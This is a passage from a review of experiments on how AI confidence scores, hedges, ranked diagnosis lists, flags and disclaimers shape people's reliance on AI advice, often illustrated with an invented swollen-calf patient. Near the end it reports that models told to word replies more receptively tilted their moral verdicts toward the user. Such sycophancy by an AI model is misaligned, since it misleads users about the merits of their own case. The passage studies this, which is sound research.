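*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of confidence scores that are too high or too low. In the study, 126 people chose which of three cities each photograph showed, then answered again after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

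| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Raising the average score by 20 points raised adoption by 29 points. This is a large effect for a change in the number alone, and it suggests that many participants had thresholds in this range. Calibrated scores produced the best decisions. People accepted more wrong advice when scores were too high and rejected more right advice when scores were too low.

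Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the problem and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters then recognised it, but participants also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its good advice, so their decisions were not significantly better.

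People can learn to correct for a skewed confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a task in which an AI judged which colour of dots was most common and the participants said whether it was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants had only the AI's confidence score to go on. After each round they found out whether they had been correct. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same final level as with a well-calibrated one.

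Li and Steyvers also modelled how people translated the stated confidence (*c*) into a belief about the AI's accuracy (*v*):

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in the score. Someone who took every score at face value would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. At the start of the experiment, the averages were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Under the formula, a typical participant therefore read a 90% score as about 89%, a 50% score as 65%, and a 10% score as 29%. Participants varied widely, but a developer who cut a score from 90% to 50% would at first lower a typical reader's belief by only about 24 percentage points.

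Learning was harder for one group, for whom the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% failed to learn this, compared with under 15% in each of the others. The task was unusually good for learning, because participants got instant feedback and the scores were informative enough for a perfect observer to reach 97% accuracy. The woman with the swollen calf, by contrast, asks once and may never find out how well her chatbot's scores match its record.

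### Words compared with numbers

Stating confidence as a number at least removes disagreement about what a word like "likely" means. Average readings of "likely" are fairly stable, ranging from 63% to 77% across the studies that *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites, but individual readings vary much more. In a 1982 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom, which *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) draws on, a quarter of the readings were below 55% and a quarter were above 85%. Among doctors who would start a risky treatment only above a probability of 80%, "likely" would be enough for some and not for others.

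People agree less about what "possible" means than about most other probability expressions. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement on most of them, but as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) recounts, readings of "possible" split into one group near zero and another near 50%. "Possible" is also one of the words an AI system is most likely to use as a hedge.

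Words can also point readers towards or away from an outcome. "It is unlikely to be a clot" draws attention to the absence of a clot, while "there is a 15% chance of a clot" draws attention to the clot, though the two may describe the same risk. *Words or Numbers?* notes that this difference typically arises only at low probabilities. The woman with a threshold of 10% could stay at home if told that a clot is "unlikely", even though she would go to hospital if told that the chance is 15%.

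People also combine words and numbers differently. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, describe work by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people heard forecasts from two advisors. The listeners' judgements were more extreme than either forecast more often when both advisors used words, such as "rather likely", than when they used numbers. A patient who gets the same hedged diagnosis from two chatbots may therefore become more confident than either answer justifies, even if the chatbots learned from much the same text and the second adds little new evidence.

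A language model can introduce new errors when it turns a number into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose from ordered lists of phrases, such as "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but sometimes chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They did considerably worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem.

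Researchers don't yet know whether numbers change reliance more than words do. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, includes only three papers on how AI systems convey confidence. One varied the wording and another varied a numerical score, but none compared the two. *When Should I Trust This?* tested both but pooled the results.

Comparing separate experiments reveals little about whether scores or hedges affect reliance more. A 20-point difference in Li and colleagues' scores changed adoption by 29 points, while Kim and colleagues' hedges lowered agreement by 14 points at most. But Li's participants were guessing cities, Kim's could look up medical facts, and the two studies measured reliance differently. A fair test would first measure what probability people attach to a hedge, then show the hedge to one group and that number to another, and include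 a third group with no AI.

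## Lists of options instead of a single answer

An AI can give a differential list of several possible answers instead of a single answer softened by a hedge or a probability score. The hope is that people who see several options will defer to the AI less than people who see one. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe the aim as showing clinicians what to consider instead of recommending what to do. The US Food and Drug Administration once stated that single outputs increase automation bias. It is plausible that lists reduce deference, but few experiments have compared a list with a single answer.

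### Three effects of a list

A list of possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of one they hadn't considered. It can also anchor the doctor on its first item, much as a single answer would. And a doctor with several candidates to think about may stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on the list.

The invented figures below show all three effects at once. Three hundred doctors, split into three equal groups, each give one diagnosis for the woman with the swollen calf. One group has no AI, one sees only "deep vein thrombosis", and one sees the ranked list of four.

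| Doctors' diagnosis | No AI | Single answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| Torn muscle | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Burst cyst | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Skin infection | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Something not on the list | 25 | 13 | 3 |

The single answer leads 25 more doctors to diagnose a clot, and the list leads only 15 more to do so. By the measure used for hedges, the list has a retained influence of 60%. But the list also adds ten doctors to the cyst and two to the infection, mostly at the expense of diagnoses it leaves out. To count every change, add up the differences from the group without AI, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

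diagnoses changed = ½ × sum of |doctors with AI − doctors without AI|

This gives 25 for the single answer and 27 for the list. The doctors who saw the list deferred less to the AI's top diagnosis but slightly more to the AI overall.

Whether that helps the patient depends on her condition. If she has a burst cyst, the list triples the number of correct diagnoses, while the single answer lowers it. If she has something that isn't on the list, at most three doctors get it right instead of up to 25.

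### Doctors with a ten-item list

A small randomised study in Japan gives some idea of how large these effects are. In January 2021, 22 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University read 16 short case histories, which an AI system had written from what real patients told it. They had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list contained the right diagnosis in eight of the 16.

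*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) counted an answer as correct if any of the physician's three diagnoses was right.

| | Correct with the list | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |

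The list made almost no difference overall. Widening could explain the gain in the second row, and crowding out could explain the loss in the third, but neither change was statistically significant. With 11 physicians in each group, both could easily be due to chance.

If both effects were real, a list's value would depend heavily on how often it contained the right diagnosis. With a gain of 11 points when it did and a loss of 8 when it didn't, a list would lower accuracy overall if it contained the right diagnosis in fewer than about four cases in ten. A list that contained it in nine cases out of ten would raise accuracy by about nine points, assuming physicians used it in the same way.

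In 14 of 88 cases (15.9%), physicians who had the AI's list left out a correct diagnosis that was on it, which Harada and colleagues counted as an omission error. Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses in about 27% of cases, so the list probably prevented more omissions than it caused, even though the 15.9% rate on its own suggests underreliance.

Physicians made a commission error, meaning that every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list, in 26 of 176 cases (14.8%). Some of these physicians would surely have written the same wrong diagnoses without the list, but there is no matching figure for the group that didn't have it. Interns made commission errors in 25% of cases and fully trained physicians in 9.4%, though only three interns had the list. Most interns said they looked at the list right after reading the case, while most of the more experienced physicians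 thought of their own diagnoses before checking it.

### How much of the list the doctors copied

In a second paper from the same study, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) compared each physician's diagnoses with the AI's list of ten. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They included physicians who never saw the list, so the difference between the two groups measures the list's influence.

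| Physician's own ranking | On the AI's list, physicians who saw it | On the AI's list, physicians who didn't | Influence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 80.1% | 69.9% | 10 |
| Second diagnosis | 67.1% | 49.4% | 18 |
| Third diagnosis | 61.7% | 43.1% | 19 |
| All diagnoses | 70.2% | 55.1% | 15 |

The list changed about a third of the diagnoses that would otherwise have been off it, whether the physician ranked them first, second or third. Its effect looks smallest on the first diagnosis, the one that mattered most to the physician, because 70% of first diagnoses matched the list even when physicians didn't see it, which left only 30% for it to change.

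The physicians with the list wrote about as many diagnoses as the other group (490 compared with 485), but 146 of theirs were not among the AI's ten, compared with 218 in the other group. Most physicians used all or nearly all of their three spaces, so a diagnosis taken from the list usually had to replace one of their own. Widening and crowding out therefore largely happened together in this study. They might occur separately more often in ordinary practice, where a doctor can keep a fourth or fifth possibility in mind.

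The physicians could only partly recognise a bad list. When the AI's list of ten diagnoses didn't include the right one, 56% of the diagnoses they wrote were still on it, about 15 points more than among physicians who hadn't seen the list. Some participants suspected that the list had affected some of their diagnoses when they couldn't judge whether the AI was correct.

Neither paper can test whether lists reduce deference, because no group saw a single diagnosis. The study shows that a list influences doctors by about 15 points, but a third group shown only the AI's top diagnosis would be needed to tell whether that is a little or a lot. The study also provides little evidence about anchoring, because it counted a match with the AI's tenth diagnosis the same as a match with its first.

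### Doctors with a single suggestion

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, whose categories reflect how suspicious the image looks. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists thought was an AI system. The system suggested one category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

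| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

These drops of 37 to 60 points can't be compared directly with the 8-point loss from a bad list in Harada and colleagues' study, so the two results don't show that lists are safer. The 8 points are the difference between physicians who had a bad list and physicians who had no list. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no readings without a suggestion. The same comparison in Harada and colleagues' study gives a drop from 84.1% to 30.7%, or 53 points, which is about as large as the radiologists' drop.

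Even that comparison is biased against the list, because physicians who never saw it also scored 34 points lower on the cases the AI got wrong, so those cases were evidently harder for everyone. The mammograms with wrong suggestions needn't have been harder, since the researchers could attach a wrong category to any image. The physicians could also write three diagnoses, while the radiologists had to commit to one category. The two studies therefore can't show whether people resist wrong AI answers better when they see a list or a single suggestion.

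*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can follow a wrong suggestion, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the AI's omissions misled people. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, and for which it gave no prompt, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they had the AI. This is a visual form of crowding out. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but the effect is large enough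 to take seriously for lists of diagnoses too.

### Lists that grow when the AI is unsure

If an AI always lists ten diagnoses, the length of the list doesn't show how certain it is. Computer scientists have developed an alternative called a prediction set, a list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. These sets are usually built with a method called *conformal prediction*.

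Take 1,000 past patients whose diagnoses are known. For each of them, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is small when the model did well and close to 1 when it did badly. Sort these 1,000 scores and call the 951st smallest *q*. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that satisfies

1 − probability of the diagnosis < *q*

If *q* is 0.92, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability above 8%. For the woman with the swollen calf, a model that gives 60% to a clot, 25% to a torn muscle, 10% to a burst cyst and 5% to an infection would list the first three. For a patient with a 95% probability of a clot, it would list only the clot. About 95% of all lists will contain the right diagnosis, as long as new patients resemble the old ones. That figure is an average over all patients, so for a particular kind of patient the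 lists can contain the right diagnosis much less often.

A prediction set sometimes contains only one answer. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) built sets for 25,000 photographs. They found that 56% of the sets had no more than one label, while others had more than a hundred.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from the varying length of conformal sets. Online participants identified objects in photographs taken from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often,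 and told participants how often that was. They didn't show the order of likelihood, so participants had no reason to anchor on the first item.

People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks. The conformal sets were also shorter, at 1.7 to 2.5 items on average, so people had fewer wrong options to choose from. Some of the benefit may have come from cases in which the set contained only one item, where the AI gave a single answer because it had good reason to. That would count against the idea that lists are always safer.

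### One answer against several

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a direct test of the hypothesis. Six hundred people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a very large set of possible labels. They had either no help, a model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. The top answer and the top ten came with probabilities, but the conformal set did not. Twelve of the photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost that the model hadn't been trained on, which made its top answer much less accurate.

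On ordinary photographs, people shown conformal sets were no more accurate than people shown one answer or ten, and were sometimes less accurate. On the distorted photographs, the sets helped somewhat, especially when they were short.

This pattern would be expected if people follow a single answer more closely than a list, because the model's top answer was right on 82.5% of ordinary photographs but wrong much more often on the distorted ones. A simpler explanation is that the sets for distorted photographs still usually contained the right label, so people who saw a set had better information than people who saw one wrong answer. They could have deferred to the AI just as much and still scored higher. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how often people chose a label the AI had not offered.

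At the end, participants said how much they would pay to keep their form of help if they repeated the task, and the amounts were about the same for every format. If anything, people undervalued the prediction sets, so they probably wouldn't choose the format that best protects them when the AI is given cases it handles poorly.

An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, also compared a single prediction with a prediction set. The people who saw sets reported more trust in the AI. This runs against the idea that a list makes people more wary, but each group had only 15 people. The comparison was also bound to favour the sets because, as Cresswell and colleagues point out, the experimenters had hand-picked images on which the single prediction was wrong.

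Straitouri and Rodriguez used crowding out deliberately. In their experiment, some people could choose only from the AI's prediction set, while others could choose any of 16 labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the restricted choice tended to give more accurate decisions when the model was well calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that people may also restrict themselves to the set voluntarily. This is sensible if the list contains the right answer 95% of the time, but not if it omits the answer half the time, as the list in the Japanese study did. A doctor therefore needs to know this rate to decide whether to consider only the listed options.

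The closest comparison of formats for clinicians is the skin lesion study by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), which Jackson and colleagues include in their review. One format gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, and another showed similar images with known diagnoses. Clinicians did better with the probabilities, and the least experienced gained the most. But faulty AI output misled clinicians at every level, including experts, so seeing all the options with their probabilities did not protect them. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that experts who are confident in their first diagnosis should ignore the AI or not use it at all. Neither of these formats gave only one diagnosis, so the study can't show the effect of listing alternatives.

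### Chatbots that write their own lists

Trials of language models in diagnosis have mostly tested whether doctors benefit from having a chatbot, not what form its answers should take. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

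The physicians evidently failed to use a lot of good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor prompts and anchoring on a first impression, but did not test any of them. The mammography results suggest that doctors can defer too much, and this trial suggests that they can also defer too little. A format that reduced deference further would have made these physicians perform worse if it discouraged them from taking GPT-4's better answers.

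Another randomised trial that Sánchez describes tested wrong advice. Forty-four physicians could consult a language model's suggestions on six cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though everyone in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Neither trial assigned some doctors to receive a single diagnosis and others a list. The distinction is also less clear with a chatbot, because doctors can ask it which item on a list is most likely or what the alternatives to a single answer are.

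### Recommendations and flags

An AI system can also soften its output by describing a situation without naming an action. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two tested an AI's style of communicating with clinicians, and one of them produced the largest effect of phrasing in this literature.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

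One group had no AI. The others saw output from a language model, either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For half of these groups, the researchers had trained the model to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

With biased AI recommendations, clinicians had about 1.5 times the odds of calling the police on an African-American man compared with a white man, and on a Muslim man compared with one whose religion the summary didn't mention. Non-experts reacted similarly. Without AI, participants showed no such bias. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant bias.

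The next table shows how strongly participants followed the AI. Each figure is the odds of calling the police when the AI's output pointed toward calling them, divided by the odds when it didn't, so 1 means no influence.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased AI | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased AI | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased AI | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased AI | 3.82 | 0.99 |

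All four recommendations had a statistically significant effect, but the only flags that did were those the unbiased AI gave to clinicians. Dividing the logarithm of a flag's odds ratio by that of the matching recommendation gives a rough estimate of retained influence. For the unbiased AI, this is about 45% among clinicians (log(1.57) / log(2.74)), with a wide margin of error, and about 16% among non-experts. For the biased AI, it is roughly zero in both groups.

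Adam told Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves. This may well be right, because the summaries gave participants enough detail to form their own view, but it doesn't explain why clinicians followed one model's flags and ignored the other's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

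The design probably exaggerates the difference between the two styles. In the recommendation groups the AI always named an action, so the odds ratio compares people it advised to call the police with people it advised to send medical help. In the flag groups the odds ratio compares people who saw a flag with people who saw none. Seeing no flag pushes people towards medical help less than an explicit recommendation does, which must account for some of the gap. A fairer test would have added a second flag, such as "low risk of violence".

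The experiment also measured bias and adherence, but not accuracy. Flags made people follow the biased model less, which is a clear gain. But clinicians also followed the unbiased model less, and nobody knows whether that improved their decisions.

The other study of style suggests that softer advice can have drawbacks. Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) studied breast-imaging AI in *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*. Jackson and colleagues report that assertive advice, which they liken to a recommendation, improved some measures of clinicians' attitudes towards the AI. A post on the lead author's blog, *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (FMCalisto, 2023), describes an experiment in which 52 clinicians compared a conventional AI agent with an assertive one. The clinicians were faster and more accurate with the assertive agent, and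 novices gained the most. That agent also adapted its tone and explanations to the clinician's experience, so the gain can't be attributed to assertiveness alone. But if firm wording helps novices accept good advice, a rule that discouraged such wording would take away some of that help. Novices were also the most misled by wrong suggestions in the mammography study.

A flag leaves out the action, but it doesn't offer several options and needn't express any uncertainty. "Flagged for risk of violence" is as blunt as "call the police". Adam and colleagues' result therefore supports a rule against telling people what to do much better than it supports a rule that favours several options over one. If the woman with the swollen calf got a list of four diagnoses followed by "Go to hospital today", the list would probably do little to weaken the instruction.

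## Why the same hedge can lose its effect or raise trust

A hedge's effect on reliance can depend on how often the chatbot hedges. "I think it's a blood clot" may sound doubtful from a chatbot that rarely hedges, but fairly confident from one that hedges everything. Most experiments on hedging show people at most a few dozen answers in a single session, so they provide little evidence about what happens once hedging becomes routine.

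### When a system hedges most of the time

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 450 participants to test how much people's reliance on the same phrase depends on its context. In the trivia game described in a 2024 version of the paper, participants saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but not the answer. They could either use the hidden answer, which won a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points.

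In one experiment, 50 people each played with two AI agents on the same 30 geography questions. Each agent used moderate phrases, such as "I believe it's", in 20 of its replies. In the other ten, the confident agent used strong phrases, such as "I'm certain it's", and the unconfident agent used weak ones, such as "It could be".

| Phrases | Reliance on the confident agent | Reliance on the unconfident agent |
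|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weak | not used | 9.6% |

People relied on the same moderate phrases five points more when the agent using them was usually unsure. The difference was larger for some phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's" (20% more often) and "I think it's" (18% more often).

They rated the unconfident agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident one, and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74%. A better opinion of the unconfident agent therefore doesn't explain the result. They probably judged each phrase against the others the same agent used. "I think it's" was the most doubtful phrase the confident agent used and the most certain one the unconfident agent used.

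If a rule led developers to remove the strongest phrases, the remaining ones might therefore gain influence. But the gain in this experiment was small compared with the influence lost. Across all 30 questions, people relied on the confident agent about 67% of the time and on the unconfident one about 41%. Without the five-point shift, reliance on the unconfident agent would have been about 38%, so the shift narrowed a 29-point gap by only about 3 points.

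The long-run effect could be larger than this, because someone who reads hedged answers every day for a year has much more time to adjust than someone who reads 30. It could also be smaller, since playing with two such different agents in one sitting may have made the contrast unusually obvious.

### A language in which hedges are common

Comparing languages gives some idea of what happens when people are used to hedges all their lives. Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and language models also hedge more in Japanese than in English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o was prompted to express how certain it was, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English.

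The researchers then had bilingual people play the same trivia game, with 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. Each of the three languages had 45 participants. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between people, such as how cautious or trusting they are, can't explain the results.

The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase was weak, moderate or strong. They used the AI's answer after 79% of strong Japanese phrases, while the average for strong English phrases across all three groups was 66%. They saw an equal mix of phrases in each language, so the difference comes from how they interpreted the phrases.

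Both halves of this result make sense if readers judge a phrase by what is normal. Where hedging is ordinary politeness, a weak phrase signals little doubt, and a strong phrase stands out. The German results partly fit this explanation, since strong phrases are common in German and people relied on them less in German than in English. For weak and moderate phrases, neither German nor French differed significantly from English.

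The extra reliance on weak Japanese phrases has other possible explanations. Different people, proficient in each language, had sorted the model's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, so the phrases weren't exact translations of each other. Those sorting the Japanese phrases classed "I think it's X" as weak, while those sorting the French and German phrases classed the same expression as moderate. This difference may account for some of the extra reliance. Participants might also trust an AI more when it writes in Japanese, although Rathi and colleagues report the increase only for answers that expressed some degree of certainty, not for plain ones such as "The answer is X".

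Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedges in Japanese don't make people safer. They measured the risk by multiplying GPT-4o's error rate when it used a strong phrase by the rate at which people relied on strong phrases, which gave 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. But this calculation leaves out how often the model uses strong phrases, and it uses them less often in Japanese. The result shows that a confident Japanese answer is riskier than a confident English one, but not that Japanese speakers follow more wrong answers overall.

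### Warnings that come with every answer

People are probably more likely to stop noticing disclaimers than hedges, because disclaimers don't vary with the system's certainty. In the audit of mental health answers described earlier, one model put a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, so a regular user learns nothing from seeing another one.

The best behavioural evidence on AI disclaimers, however, comes from people who had only just seen one. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

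One group of 100 saw the same note after every piece of advice: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The note also said that the model might not know the full context.

To measure whether people followed the right advice, the researchers used a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = (share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly by reducing both overreliance and underreliance. Two more elaborate methods, highlighting the words the model was least certain of and giving the reasoning without the answer, did not improve it significantly. However, the disclaimer did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate.

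On the jars, the disclaimer made people give less weight to the advice, but it didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

A note that is identical on every answer can't show which answers are wrong, so it probably helped on the logic questions by leading people to check, as the randomly placed hedges in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. People can reread a logic question and test the AI's argument against it, but they can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar, so a warning to verify the estimate can only make them more suspicious of it.

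Each participant saw the note four times, too few to test whether its effect fades. Bo and colleagues expect that it might, because of alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that have usually turned out to be unfounded. They suggest that disclaimers may work best on new or occasional users, and that developers could show them only when errors are especially likely. A disclaimer shown only then would work much like a well-placed hedge. Experience with other warnings makes it reasonable to predict that the effect will fade, but testing this would take an experiment that follows the same users for weeks or months.

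There is even less evidence that people read disclaimers as a sign of honesty. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice about money, health or AI. The disclaimer appeared in small print, in bold, in a banner at the top or not at all. Its placement had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them.

Participants' ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them are hard to take seriously, because people who saw no disclaimer still gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for people who saw one. One participant commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Some users evidently react this way, but a few comments don't show how common the reaction is or whether it affects what people do.

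### Hedges that cost the speaker little

Some hedges barely weaken a recommendation, at least when people advise each other. In Oba and Berger's *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, a manuscript from about 2022, participants chose which of two articles to read after seeing a comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, that recommended the longer one. Following the recommendation meant doing a little more work for the same pay. Each of two experiments had 111 participants.

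| How the comment began | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|
| First experiment: "This will be" | 63% |
| First experiment: "I believe this will be" | 63% |
| First experiment: "I guess this will be" | 20% |
| Second experiment: "This will be" | 68% |
| Second experiment: "Looks to me like this will be" | 63% |
| Second experiment: "Looks like this will be" | 44% |

Oba and Berger conclude that hedges are more persuasive when they suggest a higher probability ("probably" rather than "possibly") and when they are in the first person. They attribute both effects to how confident the speaker seems. Someone who writes "looks to me" presents the claim as their own judgement, while "looks like" leaves it unclear whose judgement it is. *The Persuasive Impact of Different Types of Hedges* (Oba, Berger and Boghrati, 2024) later extended the work to online reviews.

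The evidence that a hedge's implied probability matters is stronger than the evidence that first-person wording does. "I believe" beat "I guess" by 43 points. The 19-point gap between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), although first-person hedges also did better in a later experiment in which 400 people rated how good a product seemed and how likely they were to buy it.

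No hedge did better than the plain statement in either experiment. Because each group had only about 37 people, "I believe" could have reduced the share who followed the recommendation by as much as 20 percentage points without the experiment detecting it.

These results probably don't carry over fully to AI. In the trivia game, people relied on the confident agent 95% of the time after a strong phrase and only 52% of the time after moderate ones like "I believe it's". One likely reason for the difference is that trivia players could look up the answer, while nobody could look up whether they would enjoy an article. A mild hedge may have little effect on whether people follow a restaurant recommendation but a large effect on whether they rely on a fact they can easily check.

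Kim, Liao and colleagues' results don't clearly conflict with Oba and Berger's. In the comparison between groups, first-person hedges lowered reliance more than impersonal ones, which seems to contradict Oba and Berger, but "I'm not sure, but" also suggests a low probability. Within each group, the impersonal hedges did more damage, as Oba and Berger would expect.

A hedge's effect also depends on who is speaking. When Oba and Berger asked people to imagine a waiter recommending a dish, "I feel like this is an excellent choice" was more persuasive than "It feels like this is an excellent choice", and the advantage was more than twice as large for an experienced waiter as for a new one. If users come to see chatbots as experts, "I think" might become less effective as a warning and sound more like a professional opinion.

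### Softer wording when people disagree

A hedge may be most persuasive to someone who already holds a different view. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf is convinced she has torn a muscle. A chatbot that flatly contradicts her might put her off, while one that says she may be right but could also have a clot could persuade her to go to hospital. Retained influence would then be above 100%.

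Psychologists call this style *conversational receptiveness*, language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), Yeomans and colleagues found in 2020 that people seem more receptive when they hedge their claims, acknowledge the other side, stress points of agreement and put things positively. The researchers also linked this style to greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict.

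Isley and colleagues tested receptive language in moral advice. They took replies to people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong, and used a language model to make the replies more receptive without changing the verdict. 200 participants compared the two versions. When a person had written the original reply, participants rated the more receptive version 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to it. The preference was much weaker, at 0.13 points, when a model had written the original, probably because those replies were already fairly receptive.

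This is weak evidence about hedges themselves. The rewritten replies differed in several ways, so the improvement may have come mostly from acknowledging the other person's view. Participants also only predicted who would listen, and nobody measured whether the person asking changed their mind. The result makes it plausible that a hedge can increase an answer's influence on a reluctant reader, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies only the hedge.

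The same study found that an instruction to soften the wording can also change the answer. Isley and colleagues scored how much more a model's verdict favoured the user when the user told the story than when it read a neutral account of the same events. A score of 0.5 meant no difference, and a higher score meant taking the user's side. When the models were told to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores barely moved when the models first reached a verdict and then rewrote it in a more receptive style. A developer who wants softer wording without different advice may therefore need to make the rewrite a separate step.

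### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Other parts of an answer can raise people's reliance on it even when it contains a hedge. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers asked participants not to do their own searches.

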